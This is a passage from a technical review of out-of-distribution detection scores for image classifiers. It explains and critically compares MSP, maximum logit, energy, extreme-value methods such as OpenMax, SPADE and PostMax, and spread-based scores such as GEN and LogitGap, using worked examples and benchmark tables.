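| A | 0.990 | 0.322 | 8 | 8.01 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.322 | 5 | 5.01 |
| C | 0.636 | 0.242 | 8 | 8.45 |

MSP cannot separate A from B at any temperature because the gaps between logits are the same in both. It does give C a lower score than A, because C's next-largest logits are close to its largest. The maximum logit separates A from B but gives A and C the same score. C looks more familiar than A under log-sum-exp, even though the prediction for C is much less certain.

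To see why, take the logarithm of the MSP formula and rearrange it:

$$-E(x) = z_{\max} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and subtracting it never lowers the score. Energy is therefore the maximum logit plus a term that grows with the network's uncertainty. That term is −log 0.636, or 0.45, for C and 0.01 for A.

The bonus has a limit. Every exponential is positive and one of them equals $e^{z_{\max}}$, so the sum is at least $e^{z_{\max}}$. None of the *K* exponentials is larger than that, so the sum is at most $K e^{z_{\max}}$. Taking logarithms gives

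$$z_{\max} \le \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} \le z_{\max} + \log K$$

The upper limit is reached only when all the logits are equal. If the largest logits of two inputs differ by more than log *K*, both scores must rank those inputs in the same order. With five classes log *K* is 1.61, so both scores had to rank A and B in the same order. With 1,000 classes it is 6.91, so the scores can rank two inputs differently even when their largest logits are further apart.

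Energy uses every logit but depends mostly on the largest, and in practice it usually performs about as well as the maximum logit. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured average AUROCs of 80.96% for the maximum logit and 81.08% for energy on CIFAR-100, and 86.60% and 87.07% on ImageNet.

### Why familiar inputs get higher logits

Classifiers normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability. Suppose a training picture gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. The derivatives shrink as the correct probability approaches 1, but they never reach zero.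 A new photograph of a dog activates many of the features that training has tied to "dog", so its "dog" logit is also fairly high. If the training set had no teapots, no logit has been trained to be high for them.

This explains why the correct logit ends up far above the others, but not why it is high in absolute terms. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so it doesn't change the loss either.

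The height comes from a side effect of training. The three derivatives sum to zero, as they always do under this loss, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the total of each feature's weights across the classes. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, then pulls that total towards zero. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) found that the totals in their network were almost exactly zero. If the constants $b_k$ also sum to zero, the logits of every input average zero, and the largest logit equals its average gap above all *K* logits, including the gap of zero to itself.

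A and B could not both occur in such a network, because both become (5.2, 0.2, −0.8, −1.8, −2.8) once their averages are removed. C becomes (2, 1, 0, −1, −2), so the maximum logit and energy would both rank it well below A. A picture with a close runner-up can still have a high largest logit if the other classes are far behind. For example, the logits (5.2, 5.1, −3.4, −3.4, −3.5) give an MSP of only 0.52. Such cases, like that of the two dog breeds, are a more realistic reason for the maximum logit to beat MSP than the difference between A and B. Networks trained in other ways need not have centred logits.

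### Length and direction

A logit can be high because the feature vector is long or because it points in the right direction. Writing ‖*v*‖ for the length of a vector *v*, and θ<sub>k</sub> for the angle between the feature vector *h* and the weights of class *k*,

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

In the first section's example, *h* was (2, 1), the dog weights were (3, −1) and the constant was 0.5. The lengths are √5 and √10 and the cosine is 0.707, so the product of the three is 5 and the logit is 5.5. Doubling *h* leaves its direction unchanged but raises the logit to 10.5.

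Zhang and Xiang tested the two parts separately. MaxCosine is the largest cosine over the classes, and MaxNorm is the length of the feature vector. They left out the weight lengths, which become nearly equal across classes by the end of training. The table gives average AUROCs over six OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with three losses. Focal loss gives more weight to training images for which the network assigns the correct class a low probability, and center loss pulls images of the same class together.

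| Training loss | MSP | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2% | 81.8% | 56.9% | 81.0% |
| Focal loss | 82.1% | 81.5% | 43.9% | 80.2% |
| Center loss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 79.0% |

Direction accounted for nearly all of the detection performance. With cross-entropy, length alone was not much better than guessing, and multiplying it by the cosine gave slightly worse results than the cosine alone. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also argues that the cosine is enough. The focal-loss row shows that the maximum logit doesn't always beat MSP.

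MaxNorm's weakness is surprising, because Zhang and Xiang also found that OOD images had shorter feature vectors on average than ID test images throughout training. Presumably the lengths overlap too much for the difference in averages to help. This may be because training can reduce the loss by lengthening the vectors of easy images while making little progress on hard ones, which leaves some ID images with short vectors.

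Retraining with a classifier that uses only cosines, which removes that incentive, raised MaxNorm from 56.9% to 76.4%. Adding center loss raised it further to 89.9%, compared with 77.4% for MaxCosine. How well the length detects out-of-distribution inputs therefore depends on how the network was trained, so the results in the first table may not hold for networks trained differently.

For networks that are already trained, they proposed DML, a weighted sum of the two parts, with the weight tuned on random noise. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 82.3%, compared with 81.0% for the maximum logit. It scored about four points higher than the maximum logit on iSUN and LSUN-R, but more than five points lower on LSUN-C. LSUN-R is one of the sets that OpenOOD v1.5 excludes because of resizing artefacts, so the small average gain is not strong evidence for the method.

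### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that a low maximum logit reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help tell its known classes apart, such as fur or wheels. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so its logits are lower. On this account, a teapot gets a low score because it has no fur or wheels, and the network may have no feature for a spout.

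Feature counts fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above 1, while images of the other four activated about six.

A more detailed test used PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which the outline of each object is marked. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes, including "dog" and "train", and held out seven others, including "cat" and "bus", as novel classes. They blurred the object in each image of a known class, leaving the background sharp, and recorded how every feature changed. A feature that weakened under blurring must have responded at least partly to the object.

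This let them split the low logit of a novel image into parts by comparing each feature's contribution to the predicted class's logit with its average contribution for real members of that class. In the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise the class's logit contributed 6.23 less than average. Features that normally become active when the object is missing, and lower the logit, reduced it by a further 1.11. All other object-related features reduced it by 0.18. Missing familiar features thus explained 83% of the drop. Across all 857 novel images, the same group of features produced virtually all of the variation in the score.

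The blurring left object outlines intact, so it could miss features that respond only to shape. The detector was also weak on this dataset, with an AUROC of 67%. The familiar features were more active than average in the novel images that were hardest for the detector to flag.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis detector**, which measures the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class average and weights the features in the same way for every class. It did, with AUROCs of 88% against 60% on CIFAR-10 and 76% against 54% on CIFAR-100.
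- **Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms.** When they blurred the known objects in PASCAL VOC, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Training on extra classes should help**, because the network would learn more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network with 10 known ones raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the score still used only the 10 original logits.

The predictions came true, but they don't all support the hypothesis equally well. The Mahalanobis result doesn't hold everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that a tuned Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than energy on CIFAR-10 (93.3% against 91.9%) and CIFAR-100 (84.1% against 79.6%). Their OOD images came from other datasets, while most of the novel classes in the familiarity tests came from the same one, so the Mahalanobis detector may have benefited from differences in appearance between datasets.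 More training data would probably improve a detector under almost any theory. The blurring analysis is better evidence because it traces the low logits to particular features.

The hypothesis also predicts that these detectors can miss a new object when a known one is in the same picture, because the known object can keep the largest logit high, as the oranges did in the picture of the flying fox. A new class that shares many features with a known one will also look familiar, like the fur seals that ImageNet classifiers took for sea lions. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer suggest looking for regions of a picture that contain something of interest but activate few learned features, as a possible sign of an unknown object.

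### Does energy measure how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues claim that energy not only works but is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input", meaning that low-energy pictures are the ones the training distribution produces often. If so, energy would have a justification that the maximum logit lacks.

The argument starts from energy-based models, which define a density over inputs:

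$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

*Z* is the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that log *Z* is the same for every input, so it can't affect the ranking. Within such a model, sorting inputs by energy is the same as sorting them by density.

But this formula can turn any score into a density, as long as *Z* is finite. The resulting density isn't guaranteed to match the one that produced the training pictures unless someone trains the model to match it. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, distinguishes models trained this way from the ordinary classifiers that Liu and colleagues used, which learn only from cross-entropy.

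The cross-entropy loss alone doesn't determine how energy relates to density, because the loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. Suppose someone altered a classifier so that it added 100 to every logit whenever the picture showed a teapot. Its predictions and its loss on every training picture would stay the same, but its energy would now imply that teapots were by far the most common pictures. The constant could vary in any way from picture to picture, so the loss is compatible with any ranking by energy. Any link between energy and density must come from the network's design and the way training proceeds, such as the centring of the weights.

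Liu and colleagues do give a reason to expect some link: training lowers the energy of ID pictures. This is roughly right. If a training step moved the logits directly, log-sum-exp would change in proportion to

$$p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the first class correct, this is 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12, so energy falls. If the third class is correct, it is −0.18 and energy rises. Training therefore lowers the energy of pictures that the classifier already gets right. But the size of each push depends on the class probabilities and not on how common that kind of picture is, and the formula leaves open what happens to pictures outside the training set.

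Their own results also count against density as the explanation. They compared energy with the likelihood from JEM, a classifier also trained to model the density of its inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, JEM's likelihood had an AUROC of 67% on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while energy from an ordinary classifier had 91% on SVHN and 87% on CIFAR-100. It would be odd if a classifier that wasn't trained to model the density had learned it better than one that was. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute such failures to poor density estimates, so the comparison doesn't show that a perfect density would be useless. But it suggests that energy succeeds for another reason, and a plausible one is that out-of-distribution inputs lack familiar features.

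Energy has a clearer meaning when researchers also train the classifier on outlier pictures. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the energy of ID pictures below one level, $m_{\text{in}}$, and that of outliers above another, $m_{\text{out}}$. This cut the share of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution is

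$$-E(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that *x* came from the ID data and not from the training outliers. That is a comparison of two densities. If the ID data and the outliers are equally numerous, and a certain kind of picture is four times as common in the ID data, then $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is 0.8, whether that kind of picture is rare or common overall. A different collection of outliers would give the same picture a different energy.

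## Does extreme value theory improve on the largest logit?

In work on these detectors, "extreme" can refer to the largest number in a list, such as the largest logit. It can also refer to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest of many random values behaves and how quickly a distribution thins out in its tail. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) gives earthquakes and rogue waves as examples of what the theory can model. The theory might turn a classifier's raw score into a statement such as "only one familiar picture in a thousand looks this strange".

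*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022), short for "extreme value-based OOD detection", uses extreme values but not extreme value theory, because it doesn't fit a curve to the tail of a distribution. It records the smallest and largest numbers entering each activation layer, where the network applies a function such as ReLU. One version, XOOD-M, measures the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and their averages over the training images. Another, XOOD-L, trains a simple model on distorted images to predict from the same numbers whether the classifier is right.

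With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, XOOD-M raised the AUROC on house numbers from 89.9% for MSP to 99.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, the AUROC fell from 89.3% to 70.7%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the unknown data, it fell from 75.9% to 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. Berglind and colleagues argue that this failure isn't necessarily bad, because the two datasets contain similar things, such as trucks and pickup trucks. But those are different classes under the usual label rule, so XOOD-M seems to respond mainly to changes in appearance.

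### Two limit theorems

Extreme value theory rests on two results. One concerns the maximum of *n* independent draws from the same distribution. As *n* grows, the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only one family of curves, whatever the original distribution was (provided it settles down at all). This family is the generalized extreme value distribution:

$$P(\text{maximum} \le z) \approx \exp\left(-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

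Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the distribution is a Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail, so very large values are fairly common. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma})$, the Gumbel distribution. If ξ is negative, it is a Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit. Most statistics software uses the mirror image of this Weibull distribution, which has a lower limit instead.

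For example, suppose the chance that a single draw exceeds *z* is $e^{-z}$. The probability that 1,000 independent draws all stay below *z* is $(1-e^{-z})^{1000}$, which is close to $\exp(-1000e^{-z})$ when *z* is large. Since log 1000 is about 6.91, this approximation can be written as $\exp(-e^{-(z-6.91)})$, a Gumbel curve centred near 6.91.

The other result concerns values above a high threshold *u*. For most common distributions, the amount *y* by which such values exceed *u* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

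$$P(Z-u \le y \mid Z>u) \approx 1-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape ξ is the same as before, but σ generally differs. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $1-e^{-y/\sigma}$. In the example, a draw that exceeds *u* also exceeds *u* + *y* with probability $e^{-(u+y)}/e^{-u} = e^{-y}$, so the formula is exact with σ = 1.

The Pareto version is often easier to use. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) points out that fitting a distribution of maxima means splitting the data into blocks, taking the maximum of each and choosing among the three types of curve. A Pareto fit needs only the values above *u*, but *C2AE* (2019) calls choosing *u* the main challenge. If *u* is too low, the limit theorem doesn't apply, and if it is too high, few values remain to fit.

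### Do logits meet the conditions?

The largest logit is the maximum of *K* numbers, but the theorem about maxima assumes independent draws, and the *K* logits of one picture aren't independent. Bendale and Boult (*Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, 2015) observed that a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish. They treat the logits as a description of which classes are related, not as separate estimates.

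The logits also don't come from the same distribution, because each class has its own weights and constant, and training has pushed the correct class's logit above the others. For an image similar to the training data, the largest logit is therefore usually the one that training raised, rather than the highest of *K* similar draws. A classifier with ten classes is also far from the limit of large *n*.

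Extreme value theory fits better if each picture contributes one number, its largest logit, because the largest logits of many familiar pictures can reasonably be treated as independent draws from one distribution. A low value suggests an unknown class, so the relevant tail is the lower one. To model it, one would negate the largest logits and fit a curve to the values above a high threshold.

### One curve cannot change the ranking

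AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so passing a familiarity score *S* through a strictly increasing curve *g*, such as a fitted cumulative distribution, leaves it unchanged. For detector P in the first section, the curve $1-e^{-s}$ turns the familiar picture's 3 into 0.950 and the unknown pictures' 4 and 5 into 0.982 and 0.993. The same two pairs are wrong, and AUROC is still 92%. FPR95 doesn't change either, because any threshold on *S* has a matching threshold on *g*(*S*). (A generalized Pareto curve is flat below its starting point, so scores there become ties, which can shift the results slightly.)

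Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, make the same observation about logits, that applying one increasing transformation to all of them doesn't change their sorted order. A tail fit to a single score can therefore help only by suggesting where to put the threshold or by using a different curve for each class.

The theory is useful for setting the threshold when the acceptable rate of false alarms is very low. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 familiar images and wants only one false alarm per 10,000. It can't find that threshold by counting, but it could negate the largest logits, take *u* as the value that the highest 100 (5%) exceed, and fit a Pareto curve to those 100. The threshold is then *u* + *y*, where 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.2% of images above *u* would exceed *u* by more than *y*. With σ = 1 and ξ = 0, *y* is 6.2.

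However, *y* depends heavily on the shape ξ. It is 3.6 when ξ = −0.2 and 12.3 when ξ = 0.2. A fit to 100 values has a standard error of about 0.1 in ξ, so the data could easily fit both. For a more ordinary target, such as 5% false alarms, the hospital can set the threshold by counting. In either case, the threshold controls only false alarms, and the share of unknown inputs it catches depends on what those inputs look like.

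Separate curves for each class can change the ranking. Suppose the classifier labels an unknown animal "cat" with a logit of 8 and a familiar truck "truck" with a logit of 6. The maximum logit ranks the animal as more familiar. But if only 5% of real cats score below 8, while half of real trucks score below 6, the class curves turn these logits into 0.05 and 0.5, which correctly ranks the truck as more familiar. Such differences between classes matter in practice, as *GHOST* (2025) found that accuracy varies greatly between the known classes as a detector rejects more unknown inputs.

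This correction doesn't require extreme value theory either. With enough training images, counting how many in each class score lower would achieve the same thing. A tail curve is better than counting only if it gives better estimates from the few unusual images in each class.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult used class-specific curves in OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an "unknown" class. Preparing it takes three steps:

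1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images' logit vectors to the class average.
3. Fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances, 20 per class in the main experiment.

The curve for class *k* gives a probability that rises with the distance *d*:

$$W_k(d) = 1-\exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right)$$

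where $\tau_k$, $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ are the fitted shift, scale and shape. When a new picture arrives, OpenMax ranks its logits and reduces the top α of them. If class *k* has rank *i* and the picture is at distance $d_k$ from the average for that class, the new logit is

$$\hat z_k = z_k\left(1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,W_k(d_k)\right)$$

(The printed algorithm has $1-W_k$ in place of $W_k$, but the text describes $W_k$, and only $W_k$ makes distant pictures look unknown.) OpenMax adds up the amounts it has removed, uses the total as the logit of the unknown class, and applies softmax to all *K* + 1 numbers. It rejects the picture if the highest probability belongs to "unknown" or is below a threshold.

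Vector D from the first section, where the cat logit is 8 and the vehicles rank second and third, shows the effect. Suppose α is 5 and D is far enough from every class average that each $W_k$ is 0.9.

| Class | Logit | (α − *i*)/α | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| ship | 3 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| truck | 2 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| fox | 1 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unknown | – | – | 8.28 |

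Softmax would have given "cat" a probability of 0.99, but OpenMax gives "unknown" more than 0.99. Suppose instead that the picture has vector A, which has the same five logits in an order typical of cats, and that A equals the cat average. Then $W_{\text{cat}}$ is 0, so the cat logit remains 8. Even if the other four probabilities are still 0.9, the unknown class gets a logit of only 2.52.

The distance therefore uses the collective signal and separates A from D, which the maximum logit can't do. A Weibull curve for each class then determines how much distance is too much. Bendale and Boult chose separate curves because the logits vary too unevenly between classes for one distance threshold to work.

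They tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed known classes, 15,000 showed classes dropped from an earlier version of the dataset, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that the network confidently assigns to a class that people don't see in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, which raise one logit without raising those of related classes. It often failed to reject images of unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another kind of shark.

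Because the comparison was with softmax, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the Weibull curves and how much from the distances. The curves also have their own settings, such as the number of distances per class they are fitted to. Raising that number above 20 made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more familiar ones, and overall performance fell.

### What SPADE guarantees

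SPADE, a detector by Atienza and colleagues, uses feature vectors instead of logits. For each training image, it measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest training image of the same class. For each class, it then fits a generalized Pareto curve to the distances above a threshold. SPADE labels a new image OOD if its distance is extreme for every class. Under a related rule, the classifier abstains if the distance is extreme for the class it predicted.

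The paper's theorem covers only adversarial samples, although its title promises provable protection against OOD samples too. An adversarial sample is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The theorem assumes that the original is a training picture and that the network is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that a change to a picture moves its feature vector by at most *K* times the size of the change (*K* is not the number of classes here).

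The proof compares distances between feature vectors. Suppose the original picture is at least a distance *a* from the training pictures of the wrong class, and the classifier abstains on anything more than *b* from them. To avoid abstention, the altered picture's feature vector must have moved by at least *a* − *b*, so the alteration must be at least (*a* − *b*)/*K*. If *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.4 and *K* is 10, SPADE abstains unless the alteration is at least 0.05. If *K* is 1,000, the minimum is only 0.0005, and if *b* is larger than *a*, there is no guarantee.

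The result holds with probability 1 − τ, where τ is a small number the user chooses, provided the fitted curves are accurate. This probability applies to pictures drawn at random from the two classes, but an attacker can choose which picture to alter.

There is no similar theorem about unknown classes. Atienza and colleagues define an OOD sample as one that is extreme under the fitted curves, so SPADE detects such samples by definition. A fur seal whose features lie among those of the sea lions isn't OOD in this sense, so SPADE would accept it.

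The SPADE paper compares SPADE with MSP, ODIN, a Mahalanobis detector, a nearest-neighbour detector and CIDER, which retrains the network to form tighter classes. The tests used three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper describes SPADE as stable and efficient compared with the state of the art. The nearest-neighbour detector is the closest comparison because it also uses distances between features. But it doesn't treat each class separately, so a difference in their results wouldn't show that the Pareto curves caused it.

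### Where PostMax's gains come from

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, introduced a detector in 2024 that stays closer to the maximum logit. PostMax divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector and passes the result through a generalized Pareto curve Ψ:

$$S_{\text{PostMax}}(x) = \Psi\left(\frac{z_{\max}}{\|h\|}\right)$$

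They fit one curve for all classes, using every correctly classified training image, and count not having to choose a tail size as an advantage. But the Pareto theorem concerns values above a high threshold, and here the threshold is roughly the lowest value in the data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a good fit to the whole distribution. A generalized Pareto density also never peaks in the middle, so it can't match scores that cluster around a typical value.

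Even with a perfect fit, Ψ would be the share of familiar pictures with a lower score, not the probability that a picture belongs to a known class. Half of all familiar pictures would therefore get less than 0.5.

With Hiera-H, a transformer trained on ImageNet, PostMax had an AUROC of 87% on NINCO, compared with 83% for MSP and 79% for the maximum logit. On OpenImage-O the figures were 95%, 88% and 80%. Cruz and colleagues also set a threshold using separate validation images, some of them standing in for unknown inputs, and counted how many test images each method handled correctly. By this measure, PostMax was 5.0 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O but only 0.1 points better on NINCO.

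These gains must come from dividing by the feature length, not from the Pareto curve. PostMax applies the same increasing curve to every picture, so apart from ties, $z_{\max}/\|h\|$ alone would have the same AUROC. The threshold test would also give the same result, because it uses whichever threshold works best on the validation images, and each threshold on the curve's output has a matching threshold on $z_{\max}/\|h\|$ that accepts the same pictures.

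Dividing the logit by the length of the feature vector leaves the length of the class weights times the cosine, plus a term that is small if the constant is small. PostMax's score is therefore close to the largest cosine, which Zhang and Xiang had found slightly better than the maximum logit on CIFAR-100.

To see when this helps, suppose the weights for "dog" are (3, 0) and the constant is zero. The second feature then has no effect on the "dog" logit.

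| Picture | Feature vector | Largest logit | Length | Logit / length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar dog | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| unknown, with an extra feature | (3, 4) | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| unknown, with weak features | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

PostMax's division exposes the picture with an extra feature, which the maximum logit misses, but hides the picture with weak features, which the maximum logit catches. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, the maximum logit works because it responds to weak features, so PostMax gives up some of that information to become sensitive to features that the predicted class ignores.

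Cruz and colleagues found that extra activity was common in large ImageNet networks. For one class, the average feature length was 3.48 for familiar images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for images from five unknown datasets that the network put in that class. On smaller datasets, other researchers had found shorter vectors for unknown images. Cruz and colleagues suggest replacing the division with multiplication if a preliminary test shows that a network produces shorter vectors for unknown images, but such a test needs examples of unknown images.

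Later results also depend on the network. With a ResNet-50, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured an AUROC of 72.2% for PostMax on NINCO, below the maximum logit (72.9%) and MSP (76.8%). With the same network, PostMax was the best of the three on iNaturalist, at 88.2%. They attribute its gains to information in the features that the class weights suppress. The extra feature in the example represents this information.

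van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, compared these detectors on identical classifiers. In the two CIFAR tests, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes are unknown. The three ImageNet tests split its classes into known and unknown groups that become more alike from P1 to P3. Their OpenMax measures distances between feature vectors instead of logits, and their PostMax adds 1 to the feature length. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained only on the known classes. It includes the GHOST detector, which divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the features are from the predicted class's average.

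| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | OpenMax | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 unknown classes | 93.7% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | 91.6% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet P1 | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet P2 | 80.1% | 87.8% | 83.4% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet P3 | 86.4% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 88.6% |

PostMax was about two points worse than the maximum logit on CIFAR and at most one point better on ImageNet. GHOST fits no tail curve, yet it beat PostMax in three of the five tests. OpenMax, the only detector in the table with class-specific tail curves, beat the maximum logit only on P1, by 0.2 points. A fairer test of those curves would keep OpenMax's distances and replace each Weibull fit with a simpler summary, such as the average and spread of the distances in that class.

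## What do the remaining logits add?

The energy score uses every logit, but the largest one mostly determines the result. Other scores give more weight to the remaining logits. Some measure how spread out the logits for a single input are, and others compare those logits with the classifier's outputs for in-distribution images.

### Entropy and GEN

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier divides its probability among the classes:

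$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of the softmax probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and log *K* when all *K* classes have equal shares, so a high value suggests an unknown input. Vector A, (8, 3, 2, 1, 0), has an entropy of 0.07, and vector C, (8, 7, 6, 5, 4), has an entropy of 1.00. B and D have the same entropy as A, because B has the same softmax probabilities and D has them in a different order.

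With few classes, entropy ranks inputs much as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared the two on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Entropy had an AUROC of 86.2% on CIFAR-100 and 88.4% on house numbers, against 86.1% and 88.2% for MSP. If the top class has 99% of the probability, the way the other nine classes split the remaining 1% changes the entropy by at most 0.022.

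Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, wanted a score that reacts more strongly to small departures from certainty. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, their generalized entropy is

$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p_{(k)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(k)})^{\gamma}$$

and the familiarity score is −*G*. They set γ to 0.1 and *M* to 10% of the classes. The small exponent makes tiny probabilities count. A class with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.35 to ordinary entropy and a class with 0.001 adds only 0.007. In GEN they add 0.87 and 0.50. (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes a score that goes the other way, the collision entropy −log Σ*p*², in which the largest probabilities dominate.)

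This sensitivity is why GEN leaves out most classes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 classes have a probability of 10⁻⁸ each. If GEN included them, they would add 143 to *G*. If those probabilities rose to 10⁻⁷, still less than 0.01% in total, they would add 180. No single class can add more than 0.87, so this meaningless increase in *G* would outweigh the information from the likely classes.

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GEN on six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average AUROCs over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

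| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

GEN beat ordinary entropy on every network, and the maximum logit on all but ViT. However, plots of performance on these same test sets guided the choice of γ and *M*. On SUN and Places, two scene datasets not used for that choice, GEN led the other post-hoc scores by about one point.

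### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked with the logits directly. In their CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest logit averaged 9.02 for CIFAR-10 images and 5.51 for house numbers, while the other nine averaged −0.12 and 0.84. The familiar images therefore had a higher top logit and lower remaining ones. LogitGap combines the two differences by averaging the distance from the top logit to each of the others:

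$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\big(z_{(1)}-z_{(j)}\big)$$

where $z_{(j)}$ is the *j*-th largest logit. For A the gaps are 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the score is 6.5. B and D also get 6.5, and C gets 2.5. LogitGap can therefore tell C from A, which the maximum logit can't, but it misses the lower level of B and the unusual order of D.

Liang, Hou and colleagues argue that softmax discards information that LogitGap keeps. Their example is two logit vectors, (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have a top softmax probability of 0.70. But LogitGap barely separates them either, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543, while their maximum logits, 0.5596 and 0.9783, differ much more.

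A second version keeps only the *N* largest logits and averages the *N* − 1 gaps among them. For A with *N* = 3, the average is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. Like GEN, this version drops the smaller logits because most of the 1,000 classes have nothing to do with a given picture, and their logits add noise.

The simple rule is to set *N* to 20% of the classes, or 50% if there are only 10 or 20. The adaptive rule, which the paper marks as LogitGap\*, needs 100 familiar images and access to their feature vectors:

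1. Mix the feature vectors of pairs of images from different classes, and for large datasets add random noise, to imitate unknown inputs.
2. For each *N*, average the logits ranked second to *N*-th, separately for the real and the artificial inputs.
3. Choose the *N* for which the artificial average exceeds the real one by the most.

The top logit doesn't appear in the last step because it doesn't depend on *N*. For ImageNet, this procedure chose *N* = 88. Using real OOD images instead gave values between 90 and 110, and FPR95 changed by less than half a point. The procedure ignores how much the scores vary within each group, so the *N* with the largest difference in averages may not give the best detector.

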